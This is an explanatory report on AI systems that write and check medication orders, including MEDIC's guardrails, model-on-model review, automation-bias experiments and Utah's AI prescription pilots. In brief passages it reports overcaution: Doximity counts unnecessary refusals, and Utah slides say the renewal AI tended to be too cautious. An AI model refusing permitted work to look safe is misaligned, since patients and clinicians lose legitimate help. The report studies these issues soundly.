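MEDIC first cleans up the text with hundreds of rules, based on pharmacists' knowledge, that expand abbreviations and correct spelling and formatting. A small language model, DistilBERT, then labels the parts of the direction. Pais and colleagues trained it to copy what the prescriber wrote, including mistakes. Finally, a program fills some gaps from the drug catalogue, puts the parts in a standard order and applies five guardrails. If any guardrail is triggered, MEDIC makes no suggestion and the technician writes the direction.

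| MEDIC stops if | Example |
|---|---|
| Part of the direction conflicts with the catalogue | "Apply" for a tablet |
| One part has several values | One tablet in the morning and two at bedtime |
| There is a dose but no verb, for a drug that needs one | "One tablet daily", if the catalogue has no verb to add |
| There is no frequency | "Take one tablet by mouth" |
| There is no dose for a tablet or capsule | "Take by mouth daily" |

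For training data, Pais and colleagues took 1,000 real directions that specialists had labelled by hand and recombined their parts into 10,000 artificial directions. The extraction model's F1 was about 0.70 with only the hand-labelled directions and exceeded 0.99 with the artificial ones. In that test, it mislabelled six of 160,484 parts. But the test directions were also artificial and came from the same process, so real prescriptions could be considerably harder.

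Pais and colleagues compared MEDIC with two other approaches on 1,200 real prescriptions. One was T5, an older language model they trained on 1.5 million pairs of original and finished directions. The other was an early version of Anthropic's Claude, with up to ten examples in the prompt. Reviewers looked for errors that would have become near misses if a technician had accepted the suggestion.

T5 produced 1.51 times as many of these errors as MEDIC (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 2.31). The best version of Claude produced 4.38 times as many as MEDIC (3.13 to 6.64), and 5.87 times as many clinically severe ones. MEDIC and T5 didn't differ clearly in severe errors or in dose and frequency errors.

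MEDIC's advantage over T5 came from withholding answers in some cases. Its guardrails let it answer in about 80% of cases, a figure Amazon rounded to the nearest 20% for confidentiality. In the cases MEDIC answered, T5 made 0.58 times as many errors as MEDIC (0.33 to 0.92).

These ratios suggest that for every 100 errors MEDIC made, T5 made about 151. Only about 58 of those were in cases that MEDIC answered. The other 93, more than 60% of T5's errors, were in the roughly one-fifth of cases that MEDIC refused. T5's confidence scores were misleadingly high in the refused cases, so they could not have replaced the guardrails. By this estimate, T5 with MEDIC's guardrails would have made fewer errors than either system as tested.

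The comparison leaves out what happens when MEDIC withholds a suggestion. A technician then has to write a difficult direction and may get it wrong. The 1.51 ratio therefore covers only the systems' suggestions, and the difference in errors across the whole pharmacy could be smaller.

The general-purpose models tested are also old. In December 2023, Pais and colleagues gave ChatGPT-4 and Gemini Pro ten realistic, made-up directions. When one direction left out the route, both models added "by mouth", as did Claude. Adding drug catalogue details to the prompt improved some answers, but not the hardest ones. In a 2025 Stanford University article, MEDIC researcher Mohsen Bayati explains that training barely penalises a model for a small change such as "weekly" to "daily".

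When Amazon Pharmacy put MEDIC into live use, near misses involving directions fell by 33% (26% to 40%) compared with its previous system, which combined rules with older machine learning. Technicians adopted 28.5% more suggestions, and edits to the adopted ones fell by 44.3%.

This was a before-and-after comparison, so changes in staffing or the mix of prescriptions could have affected the result. Near misses would fall if technicians made fewer errors, but also if pharmacists caught fewer of them. The fall in edits is consistent with technicians making fewer errors, but Pais and colleagues did not measure errors that reached patients.

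MEDIC also flags possible errors by comparing a technician's finished direction with the prescriber's original, part by part. It caught 95.1% of past errors that pharmacists had sent back for correction, but was weaker on verbs and product forms, where the catalogue had gaps. It performed differently in live use. The test included only known errors, so the figure doesn't measure how often MEDIC would flag a correct direction or catch a mistake that pharmacists had missed.

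The study covered only single-line directions, which make up more than 98% of the pharmacy's directions. Longer directions, such as steroid tapers, carry a higher risk, and MEDIC usually rejects them because they contain several doses.

MEDIC rewrites an existing direction and does not choose the dose. It has no information about the patient's age, weight or kidney function. If a language model ordered gabapentin 600 mg three times a day for a patient with failing kidneys, MEDIC could turn the order into clear, complete directions for taking a dangerous dose. Its results are good evidence that software can check the wording of an order, but they don't show that it can make a model's choice of dose safe.

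### Doximity's DoseCheck

Doximity, best known for its professional network for physicians (Fortune, 2026), sells an AI assistant called Ask. *How Doximity Ask Answers Clinical Questions*, by the company's head of clinical AI (Mullie, 2026), explains how Doximity tries to keep invented doses out of Ask's answers. Doximity's design requires doses to come from a fixed set of calculators and lookup tools instead of the model's memory. A separate database links each drug to its uses, contraindications, interactions and doses. The model retrieves articles and guidelines to explain the recommendation.

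Ask is supposed to decline to answer if it finds no acceptable evidence. Doximity counts unnecessary refusals separately, which is sensible because a system could otherwise look safe by refusing too often. Mullie acknowledges that every stage can fail. A model may reason well but never find the guideline that settles the question, and an answer can pass the automatic checks despite a clinically important error.

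In a blinded audit of 50 real exchanges, physicians gave Ask an average of 4.6 out of 5, a result Mullie calls preliminary. The score combined accuracy with the quality of citations, the strength of the evidence and the handling of uncertainty, so it can't show how often the doses were right.

Doximity followed this with the October 2026 dosing research that Hughes reported. The company said the general-purpose models its tool had outperformed were full of errors, some of them dangerous. Landi (2026), in *Doximity expands clinical AI footprint to more than 190 health systems*, reported the launch of DoseCheck on 9 November and a partnership with UpToDate, Wolters Kluwer's widely used medical reference. Landi presents both as efforts to compete on reliability. By then, more than 190 health organisations had bought Doximity's AI products, up from 165 a quarter earlier.

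The claim is plausible, since a tool that looks up doses should beat a model that relies on memory. But a vendor that tests its own product can influence the result by choosing the questions, the answer key and the settings for the other models. A more useful comparison would give the general-purpose models the same drug database and calculators. It would also include many correct orders to measure false alarms, since a tool that flagged every dose would catch every overdose.

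## Review by pharmacists and by a second model

Checking a finished order is a different task from choosing a dose. The 82-year-old woman with a clot in her leg weighs 52 kg and needs 52 mg of enoxaparin once a day because her kidneys are weak. If a model suggests only "enoxaparin", her doctor has to decide how much to give and how often, and will probably come across the rule about kidney function while looking up the dose. If the model writes "enoxaparin 52 mg under the skin every 12 hours", the doctor may multiply 52 kg by 1 mg/kg, get the same number and sign without noticing that the order gives her twice the daily amount she needs.

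A more careful reviewer would work out a dose from the patient's weight and lab results before looking at the order. The reviewer would also check her illnesses to see whether she needs a drug that the order omits. This can take as long as writing the order from scratch, and a busy doctor with a finished order on the screen may not do it.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough, is a particular worry with full regimens because people may approve a complete and plausible order without examining it. When the model names only the drug, a clinician has to think about the dose. But that clinician may be tired or rushed, and may also get the dose wrong.

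Which risk is larger depends on how many errors the doctor and the model each make and how many a reviewer catches. In an invented example, a doctor working alone gets 5% of doses wrong and a model gets 8% wrong. If the doctor catches half of the model's errors, 4% of doses are still wrong, which is slightly better than the doctor alone. If the doctor catches only a quarter because of automation bias, 6% are still wrong.

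### How often prescribers make errors

Published error rates for human prescribers vary widely. *Prevalence, contributing factors, and interventions to reduce medication errors*, a 2023 systematic review of outpatient care, found dosing errors in from 0 to 41% of prescribed medicines. The range for wrong or poorly chosen drugs was 0 to 19%.

Two smaller studies show which parts of a prescription people get wrong. *Prescribing Errors and Pharmacist Interventions in Paediatric Primary Health Care* (2026) found errors in 26.1% of the children's prescriptions it examined in Saudi Arabia. Of the 145 errors, 99 concerned the dose, 16 the frequency and nine the duration, while only 13 were wrong drugs. *Pharmacologic Stewardship in a Rural Community Pharmacy* also reports 145 errors, in 1,318 prescriptions. The most common were the wrong treatment length (64) and the wrong daily dose (56), which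 was usually too high.

Most of these errors were in fields that a drug list leaves to the prescriber. A model that filled in those fields more accurately than people do could prevent many mistakes, even with imperfect review. But these rates can't be compared directly with the models' test scores, because researchers often choose test cases for their difficulty, while many real prescriptions are routine. None of the three sources gives a separate rate for tired clinicians.

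Hospitals already use software that warns prescribers about some of these errors, but prescribers often dismiss the warnings. *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* (Ong, Jin and colleagues, 2025) cites override rates as high as 95% from earlier research. Dismissing a warning is often the right decision, because many are irrelevant to the patient.

### Experiments with wrong advice

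The most relevant experiment on automation bias in prescribing predates today's chatbots. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) had 120 senior medical students in Australia each prescribe for nine invented patients. Every patient's list of requested medicines included one that was clearly dangerous for that patient. The software gave no alerts for three patients, flagged the dangerous medicine for three, and flagged a safe medicine but missed the dangerous one for the other three.

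| Result | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student missed the dangerous medicine | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Student left out the safe medicine | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |
| Wrong doses missed, all students | 55 | 9 | 72 |

The students did much worse with wrong alerts than with no alerts, even though they had a drug reference in the same program and the researchers had told them that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always check. Many apparently took the lack of a warning to mean that a medicine was safe. False alerts may also have led some students to stop looking because they thought they had found the problem.

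The students dismissed correct alerts in 8.3% of cases, far below the 95% that Ong and colleagues cite. Every correct alert in this experiment concerned a serious problem, so people may pay more attention to warnings when fewer of them are useless. Practising doctors might have caught more of the errors that the software missed than the students did.

Intensive-care doctors did much better in a more realistic test. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, tested 38 of them in a simulated ward with a mannequin and a researcher playing the nurse. The doctors chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, and then saw doses that supposedly came from an AI. When the AI's doses were unsafe, the doctors said they would stop them 83% of the time. The figure rises to 92% if it includes the times they asked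 for a senior colleague's opinion. They would also have stopped 29% of the safe doses.

This is good evidence that doctors don't accept everything a machine suggests, but the unsafe doses were extreme, and the doctors had already decided on their own doses. Giving enoxaparin twice a day instead of once is a much less obvious error, and a doctor who receives a finished order may never have considered a different dose.

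Less extreme suggestions can influence doctors too. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), 86 intensive-care doctors chose doses of the same two treatments with and without advice. Seeing an AI's suggestion shifted the amount of fluid they ordered by an average of 90 mL an hour. The shift may have been an improvement, since nobody knows the best dose for such patients.

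References can make wrong advice more convincing. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 dermatology doctors answers from a retrieval tool along with its sources. The doctors' overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, but in 48 cases the doctor had been right and the tool was wrong. Doctors kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 of these cases where they thought none of the sources supported the tool's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one source seemed to support it.

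These are small numbers, and doctors who already found an answer convincing may have been more likely to think that the sources supported it.

People sometimes accept advice they doubt. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, tested 59 nurses and nine physicians. The participants trusted wrong recommendations less than correct ones, but still accepted half of the wrong ones and rejected 16% of the correct ones. The recommendations covered diagnosis and treatment in general, not medication orders, and nobody verified the participants' qualifications.

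Experience with a faulty system may not teach doctors to stop relying on it. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) showed 105 doctors 60 fictitious patients whom an AI had labelled as likely or unlikely to respond to a made-up drug. The labels were meaningless, and after each decision the doctors saw whether the patient recovered. They still gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled likely to respond and 56% of the others. Following the labels was reasonable at first, when the doctors had no other information, but many did not learn from the outcomes.

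Expertise seems to protect only partly against wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion*, an October 2026 review, describes a test in which 27 radiologists received some wrong suggestions about mammograms. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. According to the review, the studies it covers did not directly test whether a language model's fluent writing makes automation bias worse. None of the experiments above compares a complete order with one that names the drug but leaves the dose blank, so the case against complete orders still rests partly on inference from other kinds of advice.

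### Pharmacists working with a model in Singapore

Ong and colleagues tested whether a model could help pharmacists find errors in existing medication orders. They invented 40 cases containing 91 errors, based on real reports from a Singapore hospital. The cases were complex, with a median of 13 medication orders per patient. Six pharmacists from two hospitals reviewed some cases alone and others with notes from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They had 90 minutes for each set of seven or eight cases. To get credit for an error, a reviewer had to identify the medicine and the problem, and propose a suitable and safe remedy.

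The pharmacists alone correctly identified 46% of the errors, the model alone 51%, and the pharmacists with the model 61%. These differences could be due to chance (p = 0.38). Of the errors that could cause serious harm, the pharmacists with the model identified 66%, about 1.5 times the pharmacists' rate alone. The model alone identified 52%.

The pharmacists were less accurate with the model's help on wrong dosage regimens, which include wrong doses, frequencies and durations. They got 52% of these right alone and 43% with the model. This was the only category in which accuracy fell. Ong and colleagues suggest that dosing practice differs between regions and that Claude's training text was not limited to up-to-date dosing guidelines. If so, some pharmacists may have given up a correct local dose because the model suggested a different one, which would be automation bias. With only six pharmacists,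 the drop could also be chance.

The model's accuracy went from 51% to 49% when it could retrieve the hospital's own drug guides, although the other four models improved. The cases came from errors that other pharmacists had caught and reported, which may have favoured the pharmacists in the comparison. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is long out of date, so the result is more useful as a warning about how people and models work together than as a measure of what a current model could find.

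### Real patient records in England

*A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (December 2025), which reported the venlafaxine and Monomil XL mistakes described earlier, used real records instead of invented cases. A system built on gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025, reviewed the medicines of 277 patients. One experienced clinician then went through each patient's record and the system's answer.

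The clinician thought that 206 patients had a problem that needed action, and the system flagged all of them. It also flagged 12 of the other 71, so its specificity (the share of problem-free patients it correctly left alone) was 83.1%. It identified every problem correctly in only 121 of the 206 patients, and proposed a fully correct remedy for 71 of those 121. It therefore handled about a third of the 206 entirely correctly. The paper's headline figure of 46.9% is higher because it includes the 59 patients whom the system rightly left alone.

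The evaluators sorted the system's 178 failures by cause. They attributed 153 to failing to apply knowledge to the situation and 25 to factual errors.

| Cause | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Acting without enough information | 51 | Withholding methotrexate because of an interaction, without asking the specialist |
| Following a guideline that did not suit the patient | 49 | Restarting four heart medicines for a frail woman of 80 who had stopped them nine months before |
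| Misunderstanding how British care works | 30 | Treating 2.5 mg and 1.25 mg ramipril tablets as a duplicate |
| Factual error | 25 | Applying a treatment threshold that contradicts British guidelines |
| Unsafe way of reaching the right goal | 23 | Stopping amitriptyline at once instead of tapering it |

The ramipril patient was meant to take 3.75 mg, which no single tablet contains. The system recommended stopping the smaller tablet, even though its instructions included a note that doctors often combine prescriptions to reach a dose. A better drug database would not have prevented this. The system also lacked some of the information it needed, because it had only coded data, without the doctors' written notes, and couldn't ask questions.

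Most of the failures would have done no harm (48.3%) or only mild harm (43.5%) if someone had followed the advice. In one case, the advice to stop verapamil abruptly could have severely harmed a patient who needed it to control their heart rate. The system's average score was also lower for patients taking 15 or more medicines (0.65) than for those taking fewer than five (0.83).

The perfect detection rate is probably too high, because the clinician saw the system's answer while judging each patient. The evaluators checked for this by running the system ten more times. Patients it had flagged the first time were flagged again in 96.4% of the new runs, but patients it had not flagged stayed unflagged in only 62.9%. At those rates, a typical run would agree with the clinician on about 88% of patients, while the first run agreed on 95.7%. The first run was special only in that the clinician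 had seen its answers, so the difference suggests that those answers influenced the clinician's judgments.

### Tests of several models on the same errors

A test with a fixed answer key avoids that problem. Huang, Sun and Liu (2026), in *Performance of large language models in prescription review*, gave five models 100 prescriptions from a Chinese competition for pharmacists in April 2026. The prescriptions contained 270 known problems, 94 of them in dosage and usage. These are the percentages that each model found:

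| Model | All 270 problems | Dosage and usage (94) | Interactions (33) | Drug doesn't fit the diagnosis (41) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 70.4 | 74.5 | 60.6 | 58.5 |
| DeepSeek | 64.8 | 78.7 | 39.4 | 53.7 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.7 | 63.8 | 72.7 | 17.1 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 52.2 | 59.6 | 30.3 | 58.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.2 | 44.7 | 30.3 | 19.5 |

The best model at finding one kind of error could be poor at finding another. DeepSeek found about four in five dosing errors, more than any other model, but fewer than half of the interactions. The Chinese models had an advantage because the answer key followed Chinese rules, and GPT-4o mini was an old, small model by then.

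When a model reported a problem that was not in the answer key, Huang and colleagues recorded the false alarm but did not count it against the model's score.

Abu-Farha, Abuzaid and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Performance of AI Large Language Models*, did measure false alarms. They wrote 60 short cases about children, half of them with no error. The other half had one error each: 12 wrong doses, eight wrong frequencies and 10 wrong drugs. In August 2025 they gave the cases to four chatbots in English and Arabic. These are the percentages of cases that each one judged correctly:

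| Chatbot | English | Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot | 86.7 | 85.0 |
| GPT-5 | 81.7 | 75.0 |
| GPT-4o | 76.7 | 78.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.7 | 73.3 |

Three of the four did slightly worse in Arabic, but with 60 cases a difference of a few points means little. Copilot missed one of the 30 errors in English and two in Arabic, but in each language it also objected to seven of the 30 correct prescriptions, a false alarm rate of about 23%.

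The results don't include separate detection rates for doses, frequencies and drugs. All the chatbots caught two of the frequency errors in both languages: a hormone injection ordered every six months instead of every 28 days, and doxycycline ordered once a day instead of twice. Real prescriptions would be harder to check, because they can contain several errors or leave out information that these cases always included.

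### Why a second model can miss the same error

If one model writes a regimen and another checks it, the chance that a wrong dose gets through is:

chance that the first model writes it × chance that the second model misses that particular error

The second model may miss a much larger share of the first model's errors than its average miss rate suggests. Suppose the first model gets 40 doses wrong and the second normally catches 80% of dosing errors. If the two models' errors are unrelated, about eight wrong doses get through. But if half of the 40 come from a dosing rule that both models have learned wrongly, the second model will miss all 20 of those and about four of the others, so about 24 get through.

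The results of Huang and colleagues suggest that models share many blind spots. For 58 of the 94 dosing errors, all five models either found the error or missed it. GPT-4o mini found only 42 dosing errors in total, so all five can't have found more than 42, and they must all have missed at least 16. If the models' misses had been unrelated, the expected number missed by all five would have been:

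94 × 0.553 × 0.213 × 0.404 × 0.255 × 0.362 ≈ 0.4

DeepSeek caught 74 dosing errors and missed 20. The other four models together could have found at most four of those 20, so using all five would have caught 78 at best, and would have produced the false alarms of all five. Extra models might have helped more with interactions, since Qwen missed nine and the others could have found as many as seven of them.

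These counts don't show why the models missed the same errors. Some errors may have been hard to spot, and a few entries in the answer key may be debatable. Models also learn from much of the same published text, including outdated advice such as the split weekly dose of methotrexate.

Different models can also wrongly flag the same correct regimen. One of the children's cases was a 13-year-old girl with tuberculosis on a correct four-month course of four drugs. The four chatbots each assessed the case in two languages, and seven of the eight answers were wrong, possibly because the older, more familiar treatment takes six months.

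Two products from different companies may run on the same model. According to Abu-Farha and colleagues, Microsoft had upgraded Copilot to GPT-5 by the time of their test, so a hospital that used Copilot to check GPT-5's orders might have been checking them with a closely related system. Running the same model again is no better. When Huang and colleagues repeated their test of Kimi a day later, its scores for each prescription were almost the same (a correlation of 0.949), so a second run would probably have repeated most of its misses.

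### What an independent check requires

Even a different model can miss the first model's errors if it receives the same faulty information. If the first model summarises a patient's record and leaves out the creatinine result, a second model that reads only the summary can't detect poor kidney function. An independent check requires the original record. It also requires a different source for the dosing rule, since both models could otherwise follow the same outdated entry.

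The checker should also work out its own dose before it sees the order. For the woman with the clot, it would take her age, weight and creatinine from the record and calculate 52 mg once a day. The twice-daily order would conflict with that answer, and a pharmacist could look into the difference. If the two doses matched, they could still be wrong, because both models could have relied on an old creatinine result.

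The same approach might protect human reviewers from automation bias, but the evidence on when to show them a model's advice is mixed. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026) describes one experiment in which doctors made more accurate diagnoses when they saw the advice after forming their own opinion. In another, veterinary radiologists did better when they saw it first, because those who had already decided rarely changed their minds. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a 2026 trial in which both arrangements improved doctors' diagnoses compared with ordinary references.

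Kim and colleagues had 50 US pharmacists compare pictures of pills with advice from an AI, and measured their trust in it. When the AI wrongly challenged a correct decision the pharmacist had already made, trust fell by about two points more on a 100-point scale than when the wrong advice was visible from the start. A checker that alerts the pharmacist only when it disagrees saves time, but its false alarms may be especially damaging to trust.

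Showing an AI's confidence may help people judge when to ignore its advice. *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 30 pharmacists who compared pictures of pills. When the AI approved a bottle with the wrong pills, pharmacists who saw its confidence rejected the bottle in 25 of 30 cases (83.3%), compared with 23 of 30 (76.7%) for those who saw only its verdict. The difference is just two decisions, because each group of 15 pharmacists saw only two such bottles.

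Neither pill experiment involved choosing a dose, and the tests of language models as reviewers used errors that people had made or invented. A hospital that wants one model to check another would need to test the checker on wrong orders the first model has written, mixed with many correct ones.

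## How systems in use limit what the model may write

A company can avoid many dosing errors by not letting its model choose a dose. The AI prescribing pilots in Utah all work this way. Utah was the first US state to let residents renew prescriptions through a commercial AI service, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Utah becomes first state to allow AI prescription refills* (2026).

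Medication systems differ in which fields the model sets and whether a clinician approves the order before a pharmacy fills it. This table lists them roughly by how much of the order software produces, from least to most.

| Design | What the model decides | Where the dose comes from | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names only | Which drugs or classes to give | The clinician | GAMENet, a research system |
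| Renewal | Whether the patient should continue | The existing prescription | Doctronic in Utah |
| Short approved list | Which prewritten treatment to give | Whoever wrote the list | Nolla Health in Utah |
| Draft for signature | Every field | The model, if the clinician agrees | A doctor signs a chatbot's enoxaparin order |
| Order without a doctor | Every field | The model | None of the Utah pilots |

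A renewal system sends the pharmacy a complete order, but its model can't choose the drug, so it decides less than a model that names drugs. MEDIC, the Amazon Pharmacy system, also takes its doses from an order someone else wrote.

Systems limited to renewals or a short list of drugs can work with or without a doctor's signature. The Utah companies start with a doctor approving every prescription and may drop that step later. A public chatbot can write any regimen for anyone who asks, but a pharmacy won't accept its answer as a prescription.

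### Renewals by Doctronic

Doctronic runs a health chatbot and sells video visits with doctors. Its renewal pilot in Utah started in December 2025. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, describes the process:

1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label.
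2. Software reads the drug and dosage and checks that the name on the label is the patient's.
3. The system searches the Surescripts network for a newer prescription. If it finds one with a different dose or schedule, a doctor takes over.
4. The AI confirms the drug, dosage, frequency and route. It asks whether the medicine is working and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and lab tests.
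5. It renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor.

The pharmacist can see that the renewal came from an AI system and can send it to a Doctronic doctor.

According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a licensed physician must make any change in dose or frequency and write any new prescription. That leaves the length of the renewal as the main thing the AI can set.

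Copying an order avoids arithmetic mistakes and invented strengths, as long as the software reads the label correctly, but it also preserves a dose that has become wrong. For example, the US label for apixaban normally recommends 5 mg twice a day for patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause clots. It recommends 2.5 mg twice a day for patients who meet at least two of three conditions: an age of 80 or more, a weight of 60 kg or less, and a creatinine of 1.5 mg/dL or more. A 79-year-old woman who weighs 58 kg and has healthy kidneys should take 5 mg twice a day. When she turns 80, each dose should drop to 2.5 mg, so an exact copy of her old prescription would give her twice the recommended amount.

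The AI is supposed to send such a patient to a doctor, because her case no longer fits the guidelines for a simple renewal. To do that it needs her weight, which isn't on the pill bottle.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) made a similar objection in a letter of 20 April, arguing that every refill requires a clinical reassessment, including whether to adjust the dose, and that patients could otherwise stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The board also complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system went live, and asked the state to suspend it immediately. A pharmacist quoted by Drug Topics (2026) pointed out that the AI can't measure a patient's blood pressure before it renews lisinopril, a blood pressure drug.

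### Which drugs the AI may renew

The agreement lists 192 drugs that the AI can renew, many of them for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It excludes controlled substances. Methotrexate, warfarin, digoxin and insulin are not on the list either, so the AI can't renew some of the medicines for which a wrong dose or frequency is most dangerous. The signed list includes the painkillers ibuprofen, naproxen and celecoxib, so when the Association of Health Care Journalists lists painkillers among the exclusions, it probably means opioids.

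The list has drug names and the conditions they treat, but no doses or strengths, and it rarely names a product form. Ketorolac, for example, is listed for pain and inflammation. It comes as tablets and as eye drops, and the list doesn't specify which the AI may renew. Even the shortest renewal of the tablets would give the patient six times the five-day US limit. The approved list alone would not prevent this, though the AI's clinical rules may well do so.

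The list also includes alendronate, which many patients take weekly, so the software has to copy the frequency as accurately as the drug name.

The state has since removed two drugs from the list: butalbital, a sedative used in headache tablets, and flecainide, which controls the heart rhythm.

### How doctors review the renewals

Under the original agreement, doctors would approve renewals for the first 250 patients before the pharmacy received them. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors would review every renewal after the pharmacy received it. They would then review a monthly sample of 5–10% of renewals.

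The state later tightened the first step. Doctors must now check 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines, and the state must agree, before the AI can issue prescriptions from that group without prior approval. If these groups are the nine drug classes on the approved list, doctors will have to check at least 2,250 prescriptions before the AI can do this for the whole list.

That is a real improvement, because 250 prescriptions spread over nearly 200 drugs would leave many drugs almost untested. But even 250 in one group can miss a rare error. If 1% of renewals contained a dangerous mistake, the chance of finding none in 250 would be:

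0.99²⁵⁰ ≈ 8%

Legion Health, a psychiatry company, has a second renewal pilot in Utah. Its AI may renew non-controlled drugs for stable patients but not adjust doses, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Smarter Psychiatry. Faster Refills. Safer Care*. Signs of mania, thoughts of suicide, severe side effects or pregnancy trigger a review by a clinician. Legion must show more than 98% agreement with doctors in the first stage and more than 99% in the second, according to a separate briefing from the department. August AI, which makes a health companion app, has approval for a third renewal pilot but had not begun it by early October 2026.

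### Results so far

Utah has published only limited results. About three months after Doctronic's launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Doctors were still approving every prescription, so this is evidence about the AI and the doctors together. Doctronic's own analysis rated the risk in cases where the AI and the doctors disagreed as "minor-to-moderate" at most. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, but the office judged that the system's safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office had no strong evidence yet that patients benefited.

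In later slides for the medical board, the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* reported that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, and that the system tended to be too cautious. The slides don't give the rates. If the clinicians saw the AI's decision before making their own, automation bias could have raised their agreement with it.

An earlier figure is even harder to interpret. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reported that Doctronic's recommendations matched doctors' in more than 99% of cases, according to a state spokesperson. The figure probably comes from a study of 500 urgent-care visits that Doctronic cited in its proposal to the state. The AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of those visits, but its leading diagnosis matched in only 81%. Some illnesses share a treatment, but such a large gap also suggests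 that "matching" was a loose standard. Doctronic's chief executive co-wrote the study, and urgent-care visits are a poor test of how well the AI renews long-term medicines.

None of these figures measures how often a renewed dose was right. A doctor and an AI can agree to renew an apixaban prescription that both should have questioned.

### The acne pilot

Nolla Health's system goes further because it can start a new treatment. The company announced on 5 October 2026 that Utah had authorised it to issue first prescriptions for acne. Patients aged 18 or over verify their identity, fill in a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles. The app produces a plan in 10 to 15 minutes, according to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026).

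In Utah's pilot, the AI can select only from preapproved treatments and can't write a prescription of its own (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). The permitted drugs are low-risk creams and gels such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. The state bars all oral medicines, including isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. The system must also block or refer patients who are pregnant or breastfeeding, have severe acne, or have a condition that makes the treatment unsafe.

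If each approved treatment is a complete order, with its strength, frequency and directions already written, the list removes some errors but not others.

| Error | Can it still happen? |
|---|---|
| Tenfold dose or wrong unit | Only if the list contains the mistake |
| Strength that no pharmacy stocks | Only if the list contains it |
| Treatment too strong for the patient | Yes. Tretinoin cream comes in strengths from 0.025% to 0.1%, and the AI could pick the wrong one |
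| Wrong frequency for the patient | Yes. Someone with sensitive skin may need to start with every other night |
| Same kind of drug twice | Yes. The patient may already use adapalene, a similar drug sold without a prescription |
| Unsafe drug because of a missing fact | Yes. The patient may not know that she is pregnant |
| Wrong use at home | Yes. The patient may apply too much |

A mistake in the list could affect every patient who gets that treatment. But a pharmacist can check a short list line by line before anyone uses it, which is impossible when a model can write any order.

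Acne creams also suit this design because the dose doesn't depend on the patient's weight or kidney function. Amoxicillin for children would be much harder to cover, since ten weight bands, two bottle concentrations and two dose levels would require 40 entries. The model would still have to pick the right entry, and an error could be as large as the difference between the smallest and largest doses on the list.

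### Review of the acne prescriptions

Published accounts differ on how doctors will review Nolla's prescriptions. According to ASCO AI in Oncology, one doctor approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. Doctors then review prescriptions daily, after the fact, in a stage covering 500 patients, and later review a sample each week. ABC News reports that, according to the company, two doctors independently approve each of the first 100. Doctors then review every case at least weekly for up to 500 patients. After that, they review a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or a referral to a doctor.

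The state's published rules also require two doctors at first, then weekly reviews and monthly samples, so the company's version is probably right. Under a 10% sample, a wrong prescription that causes no complaint has a 90% chance of not being reviewed.

To move to the next stage, Nolla needs at least 95% agreement with the doctors, no serious adverse events, no patients who should have been blocked but weren't, and written approval from the state. These conditions are sensible, but 100 patients are too few to reveal uncommon harm. If one patient in 100 had a serious reaction, there would be a 37% chance of seeing none (0.99¹⁰⁰). The 95% target also allows disagreement about up to one prescription in 20, although two good dermatologists might disagree about a cream that often.

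Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in real cases. The company's own figure covers treatment recommendations as a whole, so it doesn't show how often the drug strength or dosing frequency was right.

### When dose advice counts as a medical device

Utah can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and the FDA regulates some medical software as a device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts software that supports health professionals if it meets several conditions. For example, the software must not analyse medical images, and it must let professionals check the reasons for a recommendation so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

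The exemption has no separate test for doses, but the FDA has treated a list of options differently from a single instruction. Its 2022 guidance allowed exempt software to offer a professional several treatments, but not to recommend only one. In January 2026 the agency said it would no longer enforce the device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate, if the software meets the other conditions.

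For the 82-year-old woman with a clot in her leg, a tool that showed her doctor several suitable blood thinners could qualify for the exemption. A tool that recommended only "enoxaparin 52 mg once a day" could now escape enforcement if that was the only appropriate choice and the tool showed the doctor her weight, her creatinine and the rule from the label. Since apixaban or another drug might also suit some patients with a clot, a company could have trouble showing that only one option was appropriate.

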